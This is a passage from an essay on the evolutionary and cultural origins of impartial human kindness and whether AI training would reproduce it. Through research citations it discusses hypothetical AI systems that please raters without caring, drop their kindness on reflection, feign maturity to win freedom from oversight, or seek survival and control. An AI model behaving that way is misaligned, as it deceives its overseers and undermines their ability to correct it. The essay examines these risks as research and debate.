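If Tom would do the same thing either way, *a* equals *b* and the condition can never hold, whether he is cruel or kind. If he is certain to cooperate, Maya gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by taking advantage of him. The philosopher Peter Danielson recommends cooperating only with players who would cooperate if you did and defect if you didn't, so his strategy exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. LaVictoire and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that also exploits a program that always cooperates.

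Decision theorists disagree about how the other party must respond for cooperation to be rational. Causal theorists require that one's choice affect the other party's choice, evidential theorists that the two choices be correlated, and functional theorists that the other party share or predict one's reasoning. A newborn baby, a hen and a person in a distant famine who will never hear of the donor meet none of these conditions.

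Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, suggested a way round this in *Good and Real* (2006). If I decide to exploit those weaker than me, I should expect agents stronger than me to make the same decision about me, so I have a reason to treat the weak well. But this reason depends on there being stronger agents whose choices correlate with mine. Someone who doubts that correlation, or who expects never to be in a stronger agent's power, gets no reason from this argument to spare the hen.

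## Why do people care about those who cannot repay them?

Some people do spare the hen, and few of them do so because they have reasoned about agents stronger than themselves. Others donate to famine relief abroad or worry about the climate that people born in 2150 will live in. This impartial concern is a better test of the competing accounts of human ethics than parental love or promise-keeping, which biologists can explain fairly easily.

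### How far concern reaches

In 2016 the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published a questionnaire that lists thirty entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, animals and plants. Respondents place each one in the inner circle of their moral concern, the outer circle, the fringes or outside. Kelly Kirkland and colleagues used this approach in 36 countries and reported in 2023 that moral circles tended to be smaller where people trusted others less or thought their society was breaking down.

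It costs nothing to put a foreigner in a circle, so other researchers have asked about money. In 2006 Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin had students imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, then choose between various sums for themselves and $75 for somebody on the list. The amount they would give up fell roughly as

75 / (1 + *kN*),

where *N* is the person's place on the list and *k* measures how steeply generosity declines. If *k* is 0.05, for illustration, a student would give up about $71 for the closest person, $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth. The formula never reaches zero, so it leaves room for some generosity to complete strangers.

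Those choices were hypothetical, but people also give strangers real money in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers in 2011 and found that players gave away 28% on average, though over a third gave nothing. Some people also hold back for those who come later. In 2014 Oliver Hauser and colleagues let groups of five take money from a pool that refilled for the next group only if the current one left at least half. Most players took a modest share, but a minority took so much that the pool nearly always ran out.

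Charitable giving falls off with distance too. According to Giving USA, an annual estimate of American philanthropy, about 6% of the $592 billion that Americans gave in 2024 went to international causes, and less than 4% went to the environment and animals combined. Religious organizations received nearly a quarter and send some of it abroad, so the share that goes to distant people is a little higher than 6%. We therefore have to explain why impartial concern is so weak as well as why it exists.

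### Feelings that outgrew their first use

Perhaps care and reciprocity evolved for people close by and then spread to everyone else. FitzPatrick suggests one version of this, in which early humans could get by with a simple concern for whoever was nearby. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a mechanism in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them, and the only good model of a human mind each of them had was their own. They came to predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, and they began to feel some of what they imagined. This would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe.

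Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess. They add that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill because they evolved before people were smart enough to work out whom it was advantageous to help. A species that was better at mathematics when it began living in large groups might have evolved to help relatives in proportion to how closely they were related, and to feel nothing for anyone else.

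If concern spread in this way, it should depend on the cues that once marked a child or companion in trouble. The evidence is mixed. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Deborah Small and colleagues found that people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about a thousand people in 2023 and found no such difference, so the effect may be small or depend on the setting.

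The spread may also depend on circumstances. In a theory described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell propose that evolution gave people both tribal and inclusive dispositions. Signs of threat from outsiders, such as disease or competition, bring out the tribal ones, and the inclusive ones can prevail when people feel safe. Both would have raised fitness in the right conditions. This agrees with Kirkland's finding about trust. The theory is less able to explain concern for hens and for people in 2150, because an inclusive disposition that evolved for dealing with useful strangers would still have to extend to those who are of no use.

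### Credit for generosity

Generosity to strangers might also benefit the giver, even now, by improving their reputation. People admire those who give without hope of reward and prefer them as partners. If this explains such generosity, people should give more when others can see them and care little about results that nobody sees.

In a 2013 study, Erez Yoeli and colleagues invited residents of Californian apartment buildings to join a scheme to prevent blackouts. Three times as many signed up when the public sign-up sheet asked for names instead of code numbers. Bethany Burum and colleagues reported in 2020 that people paid much less attention to how much good their money would do when it was for strangers than when it was for themselves or their relatives.

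Generosity can also nearly disappear when people have earned the money and no one can tell what they gave. In 2002 Todd Cherry and colleagues had students divide money in a dictator game. Fewer than one in five gave nothing when the money was a windfall, but at least 70% gave nothing when they had earned it. When the experimenters also couldn't tell who had given what, at least 95% gave nothing. Earning the money made the larger difference, and people may have felt entitled to what they had worked for.

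Reputation explains generosity better than it explains impartiality. In 2020 Ryan McManus and colleagues found that people thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, as long as the helper didn't have to choose between the two. When the helper did have to choose, people thought worse of someone who helped the stranger instead of the relative. So a reputation for treating everyone's interests equally may put partners off. Reputation also gives people little reason to make a sacrifice as large as donating a kidney, when a much smaller gift would earn them praise.

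### What religion contributed

People may also have learned impartial concern from particular institutions and beliefs, in which case it should vary with a society's history. In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the western Church broke up Europe's clans by restricting marriage. From late antiquity onwards, it banned polygamy, marriage to in-laws and marriage between cousins, eventually as far as sixth cousins. In his account, people who could no longer rely on a clan joined towns, guilds and monasteries, where they had to get on with strangers, and they came to value fair treatment for anyone above loyalty to kin.

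In 2019 Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues reported that populations with longer exposure to the western Church had weaker kinship ties and trusted strangers more. The pattern also held across regions within Europe. In Italy, people in provinces with fewer cousin marriages in the twentieth century later donated more blood.

These are correlations, and places with a long Christian history differ from others in many ways that the researchers could only partly control for. Historians also disagree about how strictly ordinary people obeyed the marriage bans, and about whether small households in north-western Europe predated them. Trust in strangers also may not show concern for them, because trust is useful for trade and a merchant can deal honestly with foreigners without caring whether they starve.

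The western Church can't have been necessary for impartial concern. Cofnas's *The Golden Rule* describes how the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught in the fourth century BCE that people should care about everyone as they care about themselves, because all people are equally Heaven's subjects. Mengzi, who wanted concern for others to start from family feeling, called Mozi a beast. Mozi's school had little direct influence on later Chinese philosophy.

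Mozi's argument was still religious, as were those of some eighteenth-century Anglican theologians. George Berkeley and John Gay reasoned that a good God must want the happiness of all mankind, and that people should promote it because God can make them happy or miserable for ever. Gay thought it absurd that the good of mankind could oblige him to lay down his life without God's sanction. Neither Mozi nor the Anglicans extended the argument to animals. Cofnas also cites Ara Norenzayan's theory that belief in powerful, watchful gods spread because it helped large groups of strangers to cooperate. On that theory, even this religious concern for others would have a practical origin.

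The abolition of slavery is an important historical test. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that a large part of the reason slavery mostly ended was Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they have equal status before Him. They would like to think that humanity could have ended slavery without it, but doubt that history happened that way. They also note that there has been little time to see whether a society can stay universalist without such a religion.

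The British campaign against the slave trade supports them. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee in 1787 were Quakers, and evangelical Anglicans led the fight in Parliament. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable, but Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that about 5,000 Britons died suppressing the trade, and that the effort cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. But they thought the campaigners wanted above all to rid their own country of sin, which is not quite the same as concern for Africans.

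But for most of their history, Christians had kept slaves while holding that all souls were equal before God. A papal bull of 1452 allowed the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians, and many American clergy defended slavery from the Bible until the Civil War. France first abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, under a revolutionary government hostile to the Church, after enslaved people in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) revolted. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Brown argued that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades before anyone organised against it. They acted after losing the American colonies, when opposing slavery became a way to show that the nation was virtuous. If Brown is right, concern for reputation helped turn a religious belief into a political movement. Christian universalism seems to have mattered a great deal in Britain, but it wasn't enough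 alone, and the French case suggests that it wasn't always necessary.

### Arguments that widen the circle

People may also have come to care about those who cannot repay them by applying an old argument more widely. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) accepted that altruism began with kin selection and reciprocity, but thought that reasoning then extended it to other people. Suppose villagers are arguing about how to share a catch. A man who says he should get more because he is himself will persuade nobody. He needs a reason the others could accept, such as having done more of the work, and that reason applies equally to anyone else who did. Once people justify their conduct to one another in this way, somebody can ask why the same reasons should not apply to people outside the village.

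Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people somewhere they never meant to go. Humans learned to count for practical purposes, and counting eventually led them to square roots. Similarly, people who learned to argue about fairness in order to live together might conclude that a foreigner's pain, or an animal's, counts as much as a neighbour's.

But consistency alone doesn't take them that far. "Everyone should put his own village first" is a consistent rule, and so is "Harm nobody who can retaliate," which Hutchins's agents might adopt. To care about those who cannot repay them, people also need to believe that suffering matters whoever suffers it. This belief may come from sympathy, in which case reasoning only extends a feeling they already have.

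If Singer is right, a good argument should change what people do even when they have nothing to gain. He tested this with Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet in a 2020 study. They assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Among students who discussed meat, the share of campus meals containing it fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others. The effect is modest, and some students had also watched a video about factory farming, so emotion may have caused part of it.

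Other evidence shows that people can accept an argument without acting on it. In a survey of American professors that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethicists said it was wrong to eat mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating mammal meat at their last evening meal, which was not reliably different from the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

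### Does an evolutionary origin undermine moral beliefs?

Philosophers also ask whether the origin of impartial concern bears on whether it is justified. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. She starts from the claim that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. In her account, selection acted first on simple feelings that something is called for, such as a bird might have about feeding its chicks, and these feelings later shaped people's considered judgements. Ancestors who treated danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

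Realists then have to explain how selection's influence on people's values relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to match the truth. Street thinks reflection can't solve this problem, because people can only test some of their values against others, which selection also influenced.

Street argues that people who felt they ought to return favours did well because returning favours keeps your friends, just as pulling your hand off a hot surface protects you. The feeling helped them whether or not any independent truth required it. She thinks this explanation is simpler than one a realist might offer, that selection favoured people who could see moral truths. She concludes that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, not that nothing is valuable.

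Impartial concern looks like an exception. Street's list of beliefs that selection would favour includes the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, defend universal benevolence, Sidgwick's principle that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. Natural selection would hardly have favoured this belief, so they think people discovered it by reasoning, much as they did higher mathematics. They hold that a moral intuition is as reliable as it can be if it seems self-evident on careful reflection, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and it has no plausible explanation unrelated to its truth. They think universal benevolence passes this test, but egoism and favouring one's family don't.

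De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite versions of the Golden Rule in five religious and ethical traditions as evidence that thinkers reached the principle of impartiality independently. Cofnas objects that most of these don't require impartiality. In Leviticus, for instance, the command is to love your fellow as yourself, and most rabbinic commentators took "fellow" to mean a fellow Jew. He suggests that teachers in many places noticed that people behave better if they imagine themselves as the victim. He also points out that selection isn't the only influence that can undermine a belief. If Gay accepted impartiality only because of what he believed about God, and those beliefs had nothing to do with moral truth, his reasons for impartiality fail too.

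Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claims about evolution but thinks their argument defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. People who accept it have a reason to relieve a famine only if they also believe something like "suffering is bad". Few moral beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than that one, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that parents should favour their own children, it discredits the belief that suffering is bad too. And if people can independently confirm through reason that suffering is bad, defenders of family loyalty can say the same of their own belief.

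De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already answered that if every theory of what is good for people has such an explanation, none is worse off than the others. Kahane compares this to cult members who argue about what makes their leader great. Once they learn that they were all brainwashed into admiring him, they can't just go back to arguing.

Kahane's objection is very strong against anyone who uses evolution to discredit only the moral views they already reject. But it doesn't show that universal benevolence is false, or that people didn't reach it by reasoning. Realists can also dispute Street's starting point. If there are moral truths, people may have discovered some by reflection, as they did in physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Street would need an independent reason to think selection has distorted all such reflection.

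Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, thinks that even favouring one's family can pass the test, because most people would find it self-evident that they owe more to their own children. But he has come to think that egoism is less secure than concern for the general good. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants sacrifice something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give their own interests no special weight. The inhabitants of the first planet seem to him harder to defend as rational. Crisp also holds that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement, which would apply to nearly everyone in this dispute.

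### Would any reasoning agent come to care?

If reasoning leads people to impartial concern, it might do the same for any agent that can reason. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2023 that people who expect more intelligent AI systems to be more moral need to be confident of three premises:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
- The true ones are good for humans if AI systems act on them.
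- A system that knows what is moral will act on that rather than on something else.

Street's argument challenges the first premise because, if moral truth depends on an agent's own attitudes, an agent with very different attitudes could reason perfectly well and reach different conclusions. The second premise can fail even if universal benevolence is true. Hendrycks imagines a powerful system that aims to maximize pleasure in the world and decides that humans take up too much space and energy. The professors who ate mammals despite thinking it wrong give us reason to doubt the third premise, as do the callous boys who understood other people perfectly well.

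Hendrycks accepts that all three premises could be true and objects only to relying on them. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 34% chance that all three were. Yudkowsky and Soares are even less hopeful. They would be sad but not shocked if only one alien species in a hundred cared about beings unlike itself, because they think human universalism depended on many accidents of biology and culture.

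### By-product, adaptation or departure

Two questions remain for each explanation: whether selection favoured impartial concern itself, and whether that concern lowers fitness now.

| Explanation | What impartial concern would be | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings spread | A by-product of care and reciprocity | Concern follows cues of need, even where nobody teaches it |
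| Reputation | An adaptation, or part of one | Impartial people gain enough from better partners to make up for what they give |
| Religion and culture | A by-product of the ability to learn norms | Societies with similar wealth but different histories differ in concern |
| Reasoning | A by-product of general intelligence | The same arguments persuade people in very different cultures, and change what they do |

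Only the reputation explanation implies that impartial concern should still improve the fitness of people who feel it. The other explanations treat it as a by-product, which may reduce fitness but can also be harmless.

The evidence favours a combination of these explanations. Generosity falls steeply with distance, as we would expect if feelings for people nearby had spread outwards. Those feelings explain much less about why somebody would worry about fish or the twenty-second century. Arguments or religious teachings seem to explain more of that concern.

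It is harder to find out whether caring for people who can't repay us departs from evolutionary fitness. Researchers would have to follow generous and ungenerous people over their lives and count their descendants. A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead, because religious people in many countries both give more to charity and have more children, so generosity might seem to raise fitness when religion was responsible for both. A fairer test would compare people with similar incomes and beliefs, ideally siblings, who differ in how much they give to those who can't repay them.

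## Would AI training repeat what made humans kind?

Human kindness seems to have come from some mixture of infant care, cooperation, teaching and argument. AI systems have no parents or children in the ordinary sense, so whether they would become kind for similar reasons depends on what in their training plays the part of these influences.

Developers train most of these systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, in a neural network. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network takes in part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. A formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. If the network gave the right word a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The training program then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves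 each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The next time, the network might give the right word 21%, for a loss of about 1.56. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in a similar way, but to make rewarded behaviour more likely, such as giving answers that people rated highly.

People who try to predict an AI system's values often compare its training with human history, but they disagree about which part of that history the training resembles.

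| In human history | If training is like evolution | If training is like childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' choice of network design and training method |
| The genome | The weights | The program's code, including what counts as reward |
| Childhood learning | Whatever the trained system learns later | Gradient descent |

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky compare training with evolution, because both shape a mind by its results. Selection for offspring produced people who love their friends and children for their own sake. Training for good answers might likewise produce an AI that pursues proxies for that goal, and nobody could predict which ones. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes instead compare training with childhood, when a brain learns from experience, guided by drives that its genes helped build. Pope and Byrnes draw very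 different conclusions from this comparison.

### Soares's four reasons for doubt

Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, replies to people who hope that a young mind growing up among others will naturally come to care about them. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because people can often tell who doesn't really care about them and avoid dealing with such people. If caring is that useful, an AI that developers reward for getting on with others might come to care too. Soares gives four reasons to doubt this:

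- An agent can do the work that kindness did for our ancestors without being kind.
- Human kindness depends on many details of our ancestors' environment and brains, and a mind that filled in those details differently would probably not be kind in any sense we would recognise.
- Empathy in particular seems to depend on quirks of the human brain.
- An AI that did acquire something like kindness might discard it after reflecting on its own goals.

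Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making it easier to win trust and form alliances. Adopting some of an ally's goals is only one way to do that. Soares also mentions a long record of honesty, a mind that others can read, and merging completely with a potential ally. The programs that cooperate after reading each other's code support his point, since they get the full reward of cooperation without having any feelings. Guilt and blushing help people trust one another partly because people can't inspect each other's reasoning, so an AI system that could show its reasoning would not need them.

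His point about details is harder to assess. A mind that partly adopts other people's goals still has to settle how far to adopt them, how long to stay patient, what sorts of cheating to notice and how to deal with fakers. Power corrupts humans in ways we have learned to watch for, but an AI might become corrupt in some other way when it gained a kind of power that nobody had thought to guard against. The experiments on children's fairness found that human societies settle some of these details differently, and people still recognise kindness in all of them. But those societies are all human, so we don't know how much the details could change before the result stopped being useful to us. It is hard to see how anyone could find out without studying a second kind of mind.

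Soares's worry about reflection begins with people's conflicting inclinations. He imagines a man who enjoys mocking his opponents but has a slight doubt about it. After thinking it over, the man stops, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. The strength of an inclination therefore doesn't show whether it will survive reflection. An AI might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could then extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it could decide that the kindness was a mistake and remove it. Singer's escalator of reason leads people to extend their kindness, but only if they treat their indifference to strangers as the error.

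### Empathy without a shared brain

Yudkowsky and Soares trace empathy to our ancestors' habit of predicting others by imagining themselves in their place. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that natural selection may then have reused this ability to let people form a picture of themselves. Both steps work because the brain doing the imagining is the same kind as the brain being imagined.

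An AI can't start with this shortcut. It has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It also can't work out what people find funny by checking what amuses it. It has to learn about humans from scratch, as things unlike itself, and might learn to predict very accurately that a person will wince without having anything in it that corresponds to wincing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which runs on electricity and works well without blood, though someone who had seen only living arms might expect it to need some. They think kindness is more likely to appear among aliens, who would at least have evolved in some kind of society, than spontaneously in an AI.

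This argument needs some adjustment for language models. Pretraining teaches a network to predict what all sorts of people write, and developers then train the same network to write as a helpful assistant. It may therefore represent the assistant with much the same machinery it uses for everybody else. The model learns to represent other people first and itself later, which reverses the order the argument proposes for humans. If the overlap between self and others is what matters, a language model might have a good deal of it.

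Empathy requires more than overlap, though. When a woman imagines her friend's pain, the imagined pain is unpleasant, which gives her a reason to help. A network could use one representation for its own character's pain and for other people's without either mattering to it. Soares also offers empathy only as an example. Even if he is wrong about its origin, human empathy must have come from some feature of human brains, which an AI may also lack.

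### Pope's case against the evolutionary comparison

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that people should stop using evolution to predict AI. Human abilities grew rapidly in a tiny fraction of our evolutionary history, while our genes hardly changed. Some writers expect a similar leap in AI, which they call a "sharp left turn", during which the methods that had kept AI systems well behaved would fail.

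Pope thinks the human leap happened because evolution wastes nearly everything brains learn. In most species, an animal's knowledge disappears when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes carries over to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while evolution takes a single step. Once people could use culture to pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could accumulate roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result, so they don't throw away learning on this scale.

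Pope also disputes the common description of contraception as a case where a mind that evolution trained in one environment behaves differently in another. He argues that a forager and a modern office worker are different learners who grew up in different surroundings, and neither was moved from one environment to the other halfway through. Evolution supplied drives and left the brain to learn without supervision, never teaching it directly about inclusive fitness, whereas developers can correct an AI's behaviour directly throughout its training. Pope compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to refusing to trust any car because one manufacturer's cars exploded, when that manufacturer had used landmines as hubcaps.

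Pope's explanation of the human leap is convincing, but we can conclude less from it about kindness. If evolution is a bad guide to AI, optimists can't rely on it either, so they can't argue that training an AI among other agents will make it kind because living among other agents made our ancestors kind.

Soares's worries about gradient descent don't depend on a comparison with human evolution. Suppose one version of a network helps people because it cares about them, and another helps because that earns approval. If both give the same answers throughout training, they have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor the first, though gradient descent may still find one more easily than the other. To tell them apart, developers have to find situations in which they would act differently.

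### Does human learning reliably produce kindness?

If training is more like childhood than like evolution, it is encouraging that most children grow up to care about somebody. Defenders of this view say we should study how human learning leads to kindness, whatever evolutionary pressures lay behind it. The Wright brothers learned to fly by studying birds, without having to repeat the birds' evolution. Human learning also seems to lead to kindness even when a child's experience is very different from most children's. Blind children never see a frightened face, yet as far as anyone knows they care about other people as much as sighted children do.

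One version of this argument is based on an estimate of how close human learning comes to producing reliable kindness. Suppose only one person in *n* is kind enough to trust with great power over others. Picking that person out takes log₂ *n* bits of selection, the number of times you have to halve the field of candidates to leave one. One in a thousand takes about 10 halvings, and one in a billion about 30. Both numbers are very small compared with the amount of correction an AI receives in training.

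But this calculation starts with people, so it leaves out everything needed to produce a brain that learns as human brains do, and an AI lacks such a brain. Most people are also much kinder to one another than to weaker creatures such as hens and ants. An AI that was kind only to its equals might be of little use to us if it became far more capable than we are. Yudkowsky and Soares see a further problem in how much people's values differ, since an engineer wants the same result every time and human upbringing doesn't provide that.

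Another reply to Soares is that his arguments show kindness to be contingent rather than unnatural, meaning that it depends on particular causes and that different causes would produce something else. They don't show how rare kindness would be among minds that people deliberately train to be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept the word "contingent", since they called the relevant part of their supplement *Human Values Are Contingent*. The disagreement is mainly about whether developers can supply the right causes when nobody fully understands them.

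### Byrnes on inborn drives

Steven Byrnes thinks the most important causes of human kindness are inborn. On his view, children play with each other because they have a drive to play, as many young animals do. They learn to get along because they already want company. A loving family can help shape these drives but doesn't create them.

He illustrates this with a chess program let loose in a family home. It might wander until it found a chessboard, then spend the next ten years playing against itself. Even if its family were as loving as any child's, it would learn only chess. A more disturbing case is an AI that works exactly like a sociopath's brain. If people gave it a human-like body and raised it in the same home, it would presumably grow into a sociopath. Developers who wanted an AI to have a human childhood would therefore have to build in human drives, and nobody knows how to code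 those.

The evidence on human children largely supports Byrnes. Twins raised in the same household were not much alike in callousness unless they shared their genes. The Romanian orphanage study doesn't contradict him, because a child can need both the inborn motive and someone to bring it out.

Byrnes also thinks that learning to imitate text is quite different from growing up, since a language model sounds human because it has copied humans, while a child does so because of how human brains work. If a mother says "How are", a network that has learned only to predict will finish her sentence instead of waiting to answer. It would learn when other people say they are hungry, but it would have no reason to report any hunger of its own. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a new sign language, with its own grammar, when they came together in schools where nobody used one, but a network can't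 learn grammar by imitation if its training data contains no language.

One objection is that copying may be good enough. Developers already train language models to answer people instead of finishing their sentences. To predict what a kind person would write about an unfamiliar problem, a model has to represent a lot about kindness. It could then apply this knowledge even without a child's drives.

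Byrnes worries that good behaviour which future AI systems acquire by imitation might not survive many later changes in what they believe and can do. He expects these systems to learn in an open-ended way, as people did when they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, by testing ideas and building on the ones that worked. Nobody has tested whether good behaviour would last in the kind of system he has in mind.

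### Which human causes have a counterpart?

| Human cause | What it did for humans | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on carers | Infants who won over their carers were more likely to survive | Partial: training strengthens behaviour that people approve of |
| Caring for the helpless | Carers evolved feelings that put a baby's needs first | None by default, though developers could reward a system for looking after something weaker |
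| Relatedness | Helping relatives spread shared genes | None with humans |
| Equals who can retaliate | Cheats lost partners or suffered revenge | Weak: developers can train systems among other agents, but most users can't punish one |
| A shared brain design | People may feel some of what they imagine others feeling | None at the start, though a language model learns to represent people |
| Instruction by elders | Children learned whose interests count | Strong: human text, ratings and written principles |

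An AI system trained on people's ratings of its answers depends on their approval, a little like the infant who had to charm his grandmother to get food. This similarity may be more worrying than reassuring, because the training could produce a system that is extremely good at pleasing people without caring about them, especially if the raters can't check whether its answers are right.

Relatedness would, if anything, lead an AI to favour its copies over humans, since the copies have the same weights and share no genes with any human. But gradient descent doesn't depend on reproduction, so it gives copies no particular reason to favour each other. That could change if AI systems copied themselves and some versions spread more than others.

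On the cooperation account, equals who can retaliate matter more. One writer who thinks upbringing matters more than brain design imagines a civilisation of octopuses that has invented the same kind of AI we have. They must have built factories and traded across the world to do this, so he expects them to have learned large-scale cooperation and acquired roughly human values. But he fears that an AI could become able to destroy people before similar pressures had made it wise, and that it might later regret having done so.

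AI training most resembles instruction by elders, and in one respect it is more powerful than parenting. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, a girl adopts her mother's values only if she is attached to her mother. Gradient descent changes a network's weights without any such attachment. But it changes them according to what the network does, so a network could learn to describe and apply human values without caring about them, much as callous boys can understand other people perfectly well.

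The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives another reason not to rely on instruction. Human culture affected people as it did because of the brains they already had. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have moved further and further from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the idea that we can just "raise the AI like a child". Their argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would feel what readers felt when they first read about the slave trade, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could learn what those readers concluded, because it can read their conclusions without living through the same history.

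### What evolution did not have

Unlike any earlier species, an AI can read what another species has written about right and wrong. Genes can build a brain that responds to a baby's cry or a friendly face, but they can't specify what kindness is. Developers can write down a principle such as "be honest even when it is awkward" and train a network that already understands the words. This might help the network extend kindness to new cases. If it learned to respond to need itself, not only the sight of it, it might help people far away as readily as people close by.

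Developers can also select for kindness deliberately, whereas natural selection favoured it only where it led to more descendants, and favoured cruelty where that worked better. Deliberate selection can work. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, using only the tamest animals in each generation, and within about forty years most of the foxes actively sought human company. But Belyaev's foxes, as mammals, already had brain circuits for forming attachments, and they came from fur farms, where people had kept foxes for generations. He also chose them by how they behaved towards people, which is a fairly good test of a fox but would be a poor test of an AI that could work out what its developers were looking for.

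### Bringing up an AI

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik compares AI to a child and humans to its carers. She argues that parents have always faced the problem that worries AI researchers, which is how to produce independent, intelligent beings who share our goals. In her view, good parents pass on what earlier generations valued and give the child a safe place to experiment and to find new values when the world has changed, rather than trying to fix the child's goals for life. She doubts that we would want machines that suppress their own goals and merely persuade us that they are doing what we want.

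Gopnik's point applies to artificial agents that are truly intelligent and autonomous, if any ever exist. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she describes AI as a cultural technology rather than an intelligence, and a cultural technology doesn't need a parent.

Her comparison usefully describes what a good carer does, but using it to predict how AI training will turn out faces Byrnes's objection that children are born with drives that make them respond to care. Parents can also risk letting a teenager reject their values because one teenager can do only limited damage and will soon live among millions of adults who are about as capable as she is. A mistake with a very powerful AI might be impossible to correct.

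Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a research group, has proposed loosening control of AI in stages. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), he compares today's narrow systems to small children, systems with general abilities to teenagers, and superintelligent ones to adults. The paper proposes that people and AI systems negotiate each new freedom. Gradual steps seem sensible, since each one lets people see how a system uses a little more freedom. But nobody has an independent way to tell when an AI is mature enough for more freedom, and a system that wanted it for bad reasons would have a strong incentive to seem mature in the negotiations.

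### Hinton's mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton reversed the roles by proposing that developers give AI systems maternal instincts. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any smart enough AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks people will not be able to dominate it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." He has since said that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because, according to TechCentral.ie (2026), you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

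Hinton also has an answer to Soares's worry about reflection. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports a talk Hinton gave in Tenerife in October 2026. He said that a mother whose baby is crying may long to go back to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that makes her get up, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. An AI that cared about us like this would not want to remove its concern for us, even if it could rewrite its own code. The argument holds for an agent whose care already outweighs its other goals, but it doesn't help much with the AI Soares describes, whose kindness is one inclination among several and might lose out when the AI tries to make them consistent.

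The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference, saying that this is "the wrong way to frame it" and that nobody should have to give up their dignity, according to ABC 17 News. Her objection matters even if Hinton's plan works, because a baby doesn't get to decide much. Rousse (2026) discusses a similar worry in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, drawing on the writer Brian Christian. Christian notes that training an AI resembles raising a child, and that AI may one day become our carer instead. He points out that good carers sometimes refuse people what they want for their own good. An AI that did this badly could spoil us, until we became what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Human mothers usually expect their children to grow up and take over, but under Hinton's plan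 we might never do so.

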